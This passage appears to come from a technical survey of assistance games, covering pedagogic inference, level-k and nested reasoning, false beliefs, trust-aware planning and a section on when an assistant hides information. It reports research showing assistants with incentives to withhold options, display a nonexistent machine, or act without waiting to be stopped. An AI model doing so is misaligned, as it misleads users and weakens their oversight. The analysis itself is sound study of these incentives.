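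Teaching made a clearer difference in a simulated navigation task, where a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account also visited other good areas, and the robot did better afterwards. The robot learned best when it assumed her choices would be somewhat noisy. If it assumed they would be perfect, many maps were consistent with the same path, and she had no way to show it which one was right.

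### Solving for both players at once

In the paperclip game, the assistant could stay literal. In general it should take her teaching into account, which she should then take into account in turn. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, handle this loop with two equations:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_A; θ) · b(θ)

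The first equation is the Boltzmann model, except that the value Q now depends on the assistant's belief *b*. In this version, she sees the assistant's action a_A before choosing her own. The second equation is Bayes' rule. The two equations are circular, because the value of her action depends on what the assistant will believe afterwards, and that belief depends on how likely she was to choose the action. The method searches for values that satisfy both equations, one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the task. It also assumes that she can work out *b* from the assistant's behaviour, and treats her errors as part of the noise.

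In one simulated cooking task, the robot wrongly believes that its human partner wants salad, when she wants soup. She waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach. A literal robot sees the same actions and never infers this.

With four recipes and β = 5, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal pair. At β = 1, the figures were only 29% and 24%, since a very careless person can't teach much. Each robot was paired with the kind of person it assumes, so the gap measures what teaching could achieve if the person taught and the robot expected it. The equations can also have several solutions, as with the coloured bowls, and they don't determine which one a person will use.

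### Four levels and a ceiling

A cheaper approach is to go around the loop a fixed number of times. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level responds to the one just below. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use four levels, alternating between human (H) and robot (R):

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| H0 | The person pursues her goal as if alone |
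| R1 | The robot infers her goal, assuming that she is H0 |
| H2 | The person anticipates how R1 will interpret and answer each action |
| R3 | The robot infers her goal, assuming that she is H2 |

H0 is the literal person, R1 the literal robot, H2 the pedagogic person, and R3 the pragmatic robot. The real robot acts as R3 and simulates the other three.

The example is a building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places a third, and the robot places the last. An L needs one more block at the side and one more on top, while the other, wider shape needs both at the side. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

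Let *b* be the robot's initial belief in the wide shape. If H0 wants the wide shape and makes no mistakes, she always places her block at the side. If she wants the L, either position is fine, so she chooses the side half the time. When R1 sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

If *b* is 0.3, the belief rises to at most 0.46. R1 still rates the L as more likely, so it completes an L by putting the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, R1 completes the L by putting the last one at the side, so none of her actions can produce the wide shape.

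She is stuck whenever *b* is below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below 1/2. Raising β can't help, since the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. The ceiling exists because R1's model assigns a probability of 1/2 to someone who wanted the L placing her block at the side. In general, if *k* actions are best for her goal and *m* are best for the alternative, including all *k*, an action that suits both can raise the belief to at most m·b / (m·b + k·(1 − b)).

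H2 is not indifferent when she wants the L. A block on top proves to R1 that she wants it, while a block at the side leaves R1 in doubt, and R1 sometimes makes mistakes. With *b* = 0.3 and β = 1 for R1, her two options have these values, counting both remaining blocks:

| Her block | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

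A perfectly rational H2 therefore places her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. When R3 sees the block there, its belief in the wide shape rises to 1, and it places the last block at the side. The same holds for any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its best action and *b* were below 1/3, both of H2's options would be worth 2 when she wants the L, and she would have no reason to prefer either. If R1 rarely makes mistakes, she has a preference, but it can be tiny. With *b* = 0.1 and β = 10 for R1, it is about six millionths of a point, and only an almost perfectly rational person would act on that. The designer can choose a convenient β for the simulated R1, but a real person doesn't know what it is.

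Stopping at R3 gives an exactly optimal pair of policies in the games mentioned earlier where she can signal any goal without losing reward, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, H2's best actions for each goal must not overlap with those for any other goal, and each must still let the pair get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair can do better, so further levels would add nothing. The block task meets these conditions, but the paperclip game does not, because it has infinitely many values of θ and only three actions to signal them with, and because teaching sometimes requires her to give up a little reward.

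### Beliefs about beliefs

The four-level method uses a single model of the person at each level and assumes that she shares the robot's reward. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) drops both restrictions. In its interactive POMDP, the hidden state consists of the physical state and a model of the other agent. This model can include her rewards, what she can observe, and her current beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

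They illustrate this with a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer help. To know how far to trust an old growl, an agent has to predict whether the other has opened a door since then. That depends on what the other agent believes about the tiger, which depends on the growls she has heard. An ordinary POMDP can represent the other agent only as a fixed chance that a door opens at each turn.

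The belief update has more steps than the filter described earlier. For each possible model of its partner, the agent predicts what she will do, how the world will change, what she will then observe and how she will revise her belief. The agent weights each result by how well it fits what the agent observed. Neither can see or directly change the other's beliefs, so each can influence the other only by doing things the other can observe.

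Beliefs about other agents' beliefs could nest forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model fits the other agent, a level-2 agent considers models up to level 1, and so on. If each level has at most M models, an agent at level *l* has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, show that the computation grows only in proportion to the level if the agents can see the whole environment.

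An agent at any finite level of reasoning may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than its models allow. Adding levels only raises the depth at which this happens, because a complete model of her would have to contain her model of the agent, which would have to contain the agent's model of her, and so on.

### Training one level at a time

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) approximates a level-2 interactive POMDP without computing nested beliefs. Its version of Overcooked has three recipes, each needing one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen. The players can't cross the divider or talk, so they have to settle on the same recipe within a 40-step episode.

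The level-0 cooks are scripts that each make only one recipe. Level-1 partners, which stand in for people, learn to work with these scripts. The level-1 partners are then frozen, and the level-2 assistant learns to work with them. A recurrent network summarises the interaction so far, in place of an explicit belief.

The level-1 partners learned to wait for the scripted cook to choose a recipe first, and did so in 85.5% of episodes. Two agents that both wait can get stuck, and the level-2 assistant learned to go first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes. Freezing the lower level also prevents the two from developing a private code. Agents trained simultaneously always succeeded with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others.

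The assistant succeeded in 82% of episodes with ten adaptive partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with scripted partners. Five other network designs also improved, from 35–56% to 68–92%. Since one of them beat NestRL's own network, the choice of training partners seems to matter more than network design.

In a harder kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two. The assistant learned to probe by picking up an ingredient and holding it. Partners who could use the ingredient reacted after a median of 12 steps, and the others after 29. The assistant succeeded 77% of the time and the other designs between 28% and 41%, although those had trained only with scripts. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 without extra training beat NestRL in the first kitchen, with 89%, but reached only 33% in the second, where it couldn't just choose a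 recipe and rely on its partner to follow.

In a study with 25 people in the three-recipe kitchen, teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE, the strongest of the other designs. Participants also felt less rushed with NestRL and found it more adaptive. The study didn't include a version of NestRL's network trained only with scripts, so it can't show how much of the difference came from nested training.

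Every recipe earns the same reward in these kitchens, so the assistant has to predict how its partner will adapt, but she has no preferred recipe for it to discover. Its habit of going first helps here, but could annoy someone who wanted a particular recipe.

### Whether to take people literally

A pragmatic assistant draws stronger conclusions from a person's behaviour than a literal one does, and those conclusions can be wrong if the person isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that tries to infer from a person's walking route whether it may cross the grass. A pedagogic person who thinks the grass is fine would walk on it to show this. If she takes the pavement, a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is off limits, when she may just have happened to go that way.

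They prove that, in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows. U is the pair's expected reward, and the labels are those of the four levels above:

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R3 is the best response to H2, so replacing it with R1 can't help. H2 does at least as well with R1 as H0 does, by the paper's definition of a pedagogic person. R1 is the best response to H0, so replacing it with R3 can't help either. Therefore, taking a teacher literally (H2 with R1) is never worse than treating a non-teacher as a teacher (H0 with R3).

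They then tested the assumption on 60 people who had moved through small grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Half of them were simply trying to score points. The others knew that a learner would watch and then act in a different grid. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours at least as accurately as the pragmatic one. (It was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.)

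Part of the explanation is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of those who were trying to teach better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the rest. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot's. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

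A model that predicts people better won't necessarily fix this, because a model with worse predictions can lead to better inferences. An example adapted from Milli and Dragan's proof uses records of nine fetches in the two-dish kitchen. People who wanted soup fetched two onions and a bowl, and people who wanted salad fetched four lettuces and two bowls. The most accurate model of these records gives each group a 1/3 chance of fetching a bowl, so the assistant can't infer the dish from a bowl. A worse model gives the salad group a 2/3 chance of fetching a bowl and a 1/3 chance of fetching a lettuce. This underestimates how often they fetch lettuces, but the assistant can still identify the dish from a lettuce. When someone fetches a bowl, the assistant now favours salad by two to one, which is correct for two of the three bowls.

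Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. Their block task is a good place to compare the two positions. If the initial belief in the wide shape is 0.3 and correct, and nobody makes mistakes, the average rewards are:

| Person | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
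|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone (H0) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Teaches (H2) | 1.4 | 2.0 |

These figures match Milli and Dragan's ranking, but the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than one person in seven teaches. Which robot to build depends on how many people teach and how much is at stake in each case, so the ranking doesn't determine the choice.

The balance shifts if the wide shape is rare. With an initial belief of 0.01, the literal robot earns 1.98 with anyone. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with a teacher but only 1.01 with someone who acts as if alone, so about 98% of people would have to teach before it earned more on average. Its advantage is that the rare person who wants the wide shape can always get it, once she knows to request it by placing a block at the side. Practice would not help her with the literal robot. The reply is therefore strongest where people use the same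 system repeatedly and an unusual request matters a great deal, and weakest where strangers use it once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by computation on the block task, so they have no evidence yet that people learn such signals.

### How deeply people reason

To teach as H2 does, a person has to think about an assistant that is thinking about her, which is two steps beyond acting alone. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), an earlier abstract on NestRL, stops at level 2 on the grounds that people rarely go deeper. One of the two works it cites for this is a 1985 study of children aged 5 to 10, which is weak evidence for a limit on adults.

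Games designed to separate the levels provide better evidence. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. A naive player asks for 20, someone who expects this asks for 19, and each further step lowers the request by one. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), 73% of participants asked for 17, 18 or 19, which corresponds to one to three steps. A mixture of players at levels 0 to 3 and players who chose at random explained the results best.

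People may also reason more deeply with practice. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, had 394 students choose strategies for 25 repeated games in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. They classified a substantial fraction of the students as level 1 or level 2, and level 2 was more common in the last game than in the first. Students who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1. An assistant that assumes one fixed depth will therefore suit some people better than others, and may suit the same person less well as they gain practice.

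The assistant can't always tell from someone's actions how deeply she reasons. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, one student might always exploit the other player because she expected a random strategy (level 1), and another because she expected to be exploited herself (level 2). The researchers could tell the two apart only because they had also asked students about their beliefs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which players at levels 0 and 2 make identical offers.

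These games mostly involve rivals, or at least players with separate payoffs. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) studies Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited supply of hints. It compares people with AI agents at five levels. The level-1 agents learned to take hints literally, and those at each higher level learned to interpret play as coming from the level below.

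Played cards failed less often than the literal content of the hints would predict, by 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people. The higher figure for people does not necessarily mean that they reason more deeply than any of the agents. In the situations where both people and agents read more into hints than their literal content, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of people's remaining advantage came from hints about one card that were meant to point to another. None of the agents learned to use these hints well, but the online community the human players belonged to publishes and teaches its own system for reading hints.

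## People who see only part of the situation

Most of the behaviour models so far assume that the person knows what is in the kitchen. Often she is wrong about that or hasn't looked. She may then do something that looks like a mistake but is sensible given what she believes, like the Lunar Lander players who acted on imagined physics.

### A false belief can look like a different goal

Suppose the onions have always been in the left cupboard and the lettuce in the right one. While the person was out, the assistant put the shopping away and swapped them. She comes in and opens the left cupboard, which now holds the lettuce. Opening the cupboard that she thinks holds what she needs is worth 2 to her, and opening the other is worth 0. With β = 1, she opens the one she thinks is correct with probability 0.881. Soup and salad are equally likely.

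An assistant that assumes she knows about the swap becomes 88.1% sure that she wants salad. To avoid this, it has to treat her picture of the world, *w*, as a second hidden variable and infer both together:

P(θ, w | a) ∝ P(a | θ, w) · P(θ, w)

If the assistant thinks it 90% likely that she doesn't know about the swap, the update looks like this:

| She wants | She thinks the onions are | Probability before | Probability that she opens the left cupboard | Probability after |
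|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | On the left | 0.45 | 0.881 | 0.793 |
| Soup | On the right | 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.012 |
| Salad | On the left | 0.45 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| Salad | On the right | 0.05 | 0.881 | 0.088 |

The probability of soup is now 0.805. The assistant that ignores her belief would commit to salad and expect to earn 3.81, but on these figures it would lose 3.05 on average.

If she then closes the left cupboard and opens the right one, the probability of soup rises to 0.968, because she has seen the lettuce and her beliefs are now correct. The other assistant has seen one action in favour of each dish, so its probability of soup returns to 1/2.

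People make inferences like this about each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled these inferences using a scene with two parking lots and three kinds of food truck. Participants watched a character walk around, then rated what it believed and which food it preferred. If the character can already see a Korean truck but walks on to check the other lot, it probably hopes for something better. If it finds a Lebanese truck there and comes back for Korean food, the best explanation is that it wanted the third kind, which isn't there. A model that left out beliefs could hardly reach that answer, since no path leads to a missing truck. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, describe the task as jointly inferring what someone wants, what she believes and what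 she has been able to see.

Joint inference is difficult because a strange belief and a strange goal can explain the same behaviour. When Reddy and colleagues studied Lunar Lander players using only one task, their method could explain anything a player did as the result of her expecting every action to take her straight to the target. They therefore used several tasks with known goals and assumed that the physics a player imagined was fairly close to the real physics. In a simulated navigation task, standard reward inference, which assumes that the person knows how the world works, learned the wrong rewards. Learning the rewards and the imagined physics together did better than chance but much worse than learning the physics first.

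The physics inferred for the real players was slower than the game's, which fits how they kept crashing as though they underestimated gravity. When the assistant used this physics to correct their commands, players' agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't statistically significant.

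In more recent work, *Decision-Theoretic Learning of Human Perception in Uncertain Environments*, Alali, Lan and colleagues try to infer a person's whole map of her surroundings. They use a rescue maze with five uncertain cells. Four may each be empty or a wall, and the fifth may be empty or hold an injured person, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible mazes. For each maze, they train a Boltzmann-rational policy and a network that predicts what the person will observe next, and they multiply the probabilities along her route. This method identified the right maze more reliably than two simpler ones. However, all the routes came from simulated people who had learned to act in the maze they were in. The experiment shows that an assistant can learn about the world by watching someone who knows it, but it does not test how well the method detects a false belief.

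### What changes in the assistance game

An assistant that knows more than the person about the onions can do something new, which is to tell her, or not tell her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this choice by adding observations to the assistance game:

⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω_H, Ω_A}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Neither the person nor the assistant necessarily sees the state any more. Ω_H and Ω_A are the sets of things the person and the assistant can observe. O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A) is the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions.

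The coordinator construction no longer works when people see only part of the situation, because it relied on θ being the only private information. Both players may now learn something private at every step, so a rule must specify an action for every private history, and the problem is again as hard as a general Dec-POMDP. Malik and colleagues' shortcut also fails, because the person may not know the full state.

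Fixing her policy still gives a POMDP, but a larger one. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, put her internal state *I*, which can include her own beliefs, into the assistant's planning state alongside *s*. Leaving out what the assistant observes, one step is

P(s′, I′ | s, I, a_A) = Σ π_H(a_H | I) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · O(o_H | s′, a_H, a_A) · U(I′ | I, a_H, o_H)

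where the sum covers her possible actions and observations. The new factor U describes how she revises her beliefs, so the designer now has to model how she learns as well as how she acts. In their set-up, the machine proposes an action and the person can override it at some cost to herself. This creates a trade-off. A driver who doesn't know that the road ahead is closed may reject a detour, so the machine has to bring her beliefs close enough to its own for her to accept its help, and that may itself take time or effort.

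### Hiding things to tell her something

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the person could produce the second from the first, by dropping or blurring parts of it, without knowing the state.

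An assistant with the same goal as the person often has good reason to reveal information to her. In one of their examples, the assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then do nothing, for a reward of 0, or run an experiment, for a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the experiment's average reward is −0.5, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average reward rises to 0.5. They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

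This changes when the assistant has information that the human lacks. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips. Only some versions work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list. She earns 1 for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise. The assistant's best strategy is to hide every incompatible version, so that any version she picks will work. She needs no special code to interpret the list and can read it as if it were unedited.

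The reason to hide entries disappears if the assistant can send her a message. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can send the person unlimited information, with no time or effort required, some optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions. They also admit that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them, so systems that can talk probably still have some incentive to interfere.

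### Hiding things to find out what she wants

An assistant may also change what a person sees because her reaction will reveal her preferences. In one example, she chooses one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a machine suits graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little whether the processor is from AMD or Intel. The right choice now is worth 1. Later the assistant will choose a machine for her, and picking the right kind will be worth 10.

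If both available machines are CPU machines, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. If she is equally likely to prefer CPU or GPU machines, she and the assistant earn 1 now and 5 later on average. If the assistant makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals which type she prefers, and they earn at least 10. But the screen then shows her a machine that isn't there, which goes further than leaving something out.

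She could avoid this by using her choice as a code, taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. That is also optimal, but it requires an agreement nobody has made, and she would have to ignore which of the two machines she likes better. A more realistic remedy is to let her send messages to the assistant. With free channels in both directions, some optimal pair of policies has no interference, and she can choose what she likes. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because she has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues point out that asking her would settle a single decision, but they are concerned with cases that involve too many decisions to ask about each one.

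### Hiding things to make her choice easier

Even when neither player has private information, the assistant may withhold information because the human makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two options for a command. One is worthless, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better option. After reading the summary, she expects the better option to be worth 4.

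For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the average rewards are:

Manual: ½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.862

Summary: 4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928

The manual makes her slightly more careful when the stakes are 7, when she would rarely have chosen wrongly anyway. When the stakes are 1, it makes her much less careful, and she picks the worthless option 27% of the time. The assistant should therefore show her the summary.

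Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the manual's length does not appear in the formula. The effect comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people are more careless when less is at stake. A different model of human error might not produce the effect, and Emmons and colleagues did not test it on people.

If she never makes mistakes, both documents earn 4, so the assistant has no reason to hide the manual. It also has no reason to hide it if she is careless enough, which corresponds to a low β. At β = 0.1, the manual earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39. The paper proves that, for any single decision, more information is at least as good once β is small enough. But raising the stakes has the same effect as raising β, so for every β there is some game in which the assistant does best to interfere.

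### Judging the policy as a whole

In the CUDA example, "interference" is a slightly odd word for what the assistant does. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes in this sense if, at some step, the assistant could follow a different rule that would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give more informative observations to someone who knew the rule. By this standard, hiding the incompatible versions isn't interference, but an assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle where she can see may be interfering.

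They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this sense. They build the policy one step at a time. At each step, they consider the rules that belong to some optimal pair and choose the one that leaves her with the least average uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. If another rule had the same effects and gave her strictly more information, she could blur the extra information herself and act as before, so that rule would also belong to an optimal pair. But it would leave her with less uncertainty than the minimum, which is impossible.

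This extends to two players the familiar result that extra information never hurts a single rational decision-maker. It depends on her knowing the assistant's policy and playing her half of the optimal pair. The computer user who just picks her favourite and the careless reader of the manual don't do this. When paired with either of them, the best assistant can interfere by both definitions.

Knowing the assistant's policy also lets the user keep calibrated beliefs even when the assistant hides things from her, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". A user who doesn't know that the assistant filters the list might conclude that a version missing from it no longer exists.

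### How much to hide

To see how these incentives trade off, they simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products but cannot talk to her. She then picks among the products still visible, using a Boltzmann rule based only on their first numbers. The assistant's best choice is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting each number it can't see as 0.5.

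Their simulations covered a range of β, and the two extremes are simple enough to work out exactly. These are the average values when the assistant sees two of the second numbers:

| Products hidden | She picks at random | She always picks the best number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If she picks at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. If she picks carefully, it should hide only one, because hiding more makes less use of what she knows. The simulations showed the same pattern at very low and higher values of β. They also showed that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that the more private information an assistant has, the more it gains by hiding. These results assume that the assistant knows how careful she is.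 If it underestimates her, it will take over choices that she would make better herself.

### Whether to wait for permission

Private information also affects whether an assistant should let a person stop it. In the original off-switch game (2017), an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. If she is rational and fully informed, it never has a reason to avoid being stopped. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can have a reason when each knows something the other doesn't, even though both want the same thing. In the paper's example, only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its file-deleting code is of the old or the new type. Old code earns 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code earns −5 and 5. If the assistant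 always waits, she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 7/4. If it could tell her the type of code, it could always wait and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if it knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In some games, however, giving her more information or letting the assistant send a few more messages makes it optimal for the assistant to wait less often.

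### Counting the same evidence twice

Telling the person everything works only if she uses it well, and people tend to go wrong when advice rests on evidence they already have. A doctor who has read an X-ray may take an AI system's agreement as independent confirmation, although the system has looked at the same X-ray. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse its effect by splitting the benefit of advice into two parts:

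loss alone − loss with advice = v(A | H) − penalty

Loss measures how far decisions fall short, for example by squared error. v(A | H) is how much the advice A would reduce a person's loss if she combined it perfectly with her own information H. The penalty is the extra loss from combining it badly. Advice makes her worse off whenever the penalty exceeds v(A | H).

In their main model, she estimates an unknown quantity, and she and the AI system each average a number of noisy cues. The overlap λ is the share of the system's cues that she already has. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how much someone knows. It is τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for her cues and τ_A for the system's. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the losses are:

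Alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

With advice, ignoring the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

AI system alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

The table takes τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.6, so she already has six in ten of the system's cues.

| Precision of the AI system | Person alone | With advice, ignoring the overlap | With advice, used perfectly | AI system alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.833 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.459 | 0.556 |
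| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

In the first row, the advice could have reduced her loss by 0.0085, but counting evidence twice adds 0.0126, so she would do better without the advice. In the second, she and the system do better together than either does alone. In the third, the system does better without her, although someone who used its advice perfectly would do slightly better than the system alone.

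Which of these patterns occurs depends on the overlap. When the overlap is below one half, even weak advice helps her. With these precisions, the middle pattern disappears once λ exceeds 0.75, and the better of the two should then decide alone. Amin and colleagues argue that a more capable system doesn't necessarily have less overlap, because if it draws more cues from the same sources, the share she already has stays about the same. They conclude that a good enough system will eventually do better alone, unless people learn to use its advice better. The analysis is purely theoretical and assumes she ignores the overlap completely and never learns from experience.

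They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. Suppose the system in the first row averaged only the cues she lacks. Its precision would fall from 0.2 to 0.08, but its advice really would be independent of what she knows, so she would combine the two correctly. Her loss would be 1/2.08 = 0.481, which is lower than she could achieve by using the original advice perfectly. The system would need information about which cues she already has.

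## Trust and willingness to adapt: hidden states that the assistant changes

A robot that drops a glass in front of someone loses some of her trust, and one that keeps pulling towards a different bottle may persuade her to go along with it. In both cases the robot's action changes the hidden state it is trying to estimate.

The Bayes filter already allows for a hidden state that the assistant changes, because its prediction step includes the assistant's latest action. Planning changes more. When the hidden state was a dish she had settled on, an action could earn reward and bring information. Now it can also change the hidden state, which affects later rewards. The designer therefore needs a rule for how that state responds to what she sees the assistant do, much like the rule for revising her beliefs in Çelikok and colleagues' model. The Bellman equation combines all three effects in a single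 value, so the best action may be one that earns little reward and reveals nothing but makes her more willing to rely on the assistant later.

### Trust as a summary of the past

How she treats a robot today could depend on everything it has done so far. Chen and colleagues assume that a single number, her trust, summarises the history well enough to predict her. In their table-clearing task, the robot reaches for an object, and she either lets it carry on or takes the object herself. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, with these rewards:

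| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | She takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The behaviour model uses the sigmoid function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It first converts trust, *u*, into *b*, her estimate of the probability that the robot will manage this object: b = S(g·u + h), with *g* and *h* fitted separately for each kind of object. The probability that she lets the robot carry on is then

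S(b · reward if it succeeds + (1 − b) · reward if it drops the object)

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, since taking the object herself is worth 0. For the glass, the number in the brackets is 12*b* − 9. If she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass, she lets it carry on 5% of the time. If she thinks it has a 90% chance, she lets it carry on 86% of the time. For a bottle, the number is *b*, so she lets the robot carry on at least half the time, however little she trusts it.

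Trust follows a linear-Gaussian rule. After each outcome, her new trust is drawn from a normal distribution with mean k·u + c, where *k* and *c* depend on the object and on what happened to it. The researchers fit both models to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, decided whether to intervene, and answered a four-question trust questionnaire after every object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more when it had been high. When people took the object themselves, their trust stayed level or fell slightly.

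The evidence that trust helps to predict behaviour is weak. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for a model in which her estimate for each object never changes, so the data are about 21 times as probable under the trust model. But the trust model has at least three more parameters. Akaike's criterion, a standard correction, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which would remove almost all of the gain.

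### Bottles first

Chen and colleagues then tested a planner built on this model. The robot never saw the questionnaire answers, so it had to estimate trust. It always succeeded in these trials, so any intervention wasted reward. The trust planner took the bottles first, then the can and finally the glass. The comparison robot ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass.

In the online experiment with 201 people, the trust planner's partners intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the experiment with a real robot and 20 people, its partners never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass. Team reward was significantly higher in both experiments.

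The trials are good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence for the value of tracking trust, because a robot with a fixed rule to start with the bottles would have behaved in much the same way, and the researchers didn't test one. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. This may be partly because early outcomes affected trust more than later ones, so a robot that started with the glass gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it try. The fitted rule doesn't capture the larger effect of early outcomes, because its coefficients are the same at every step.

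### Failing on purpose

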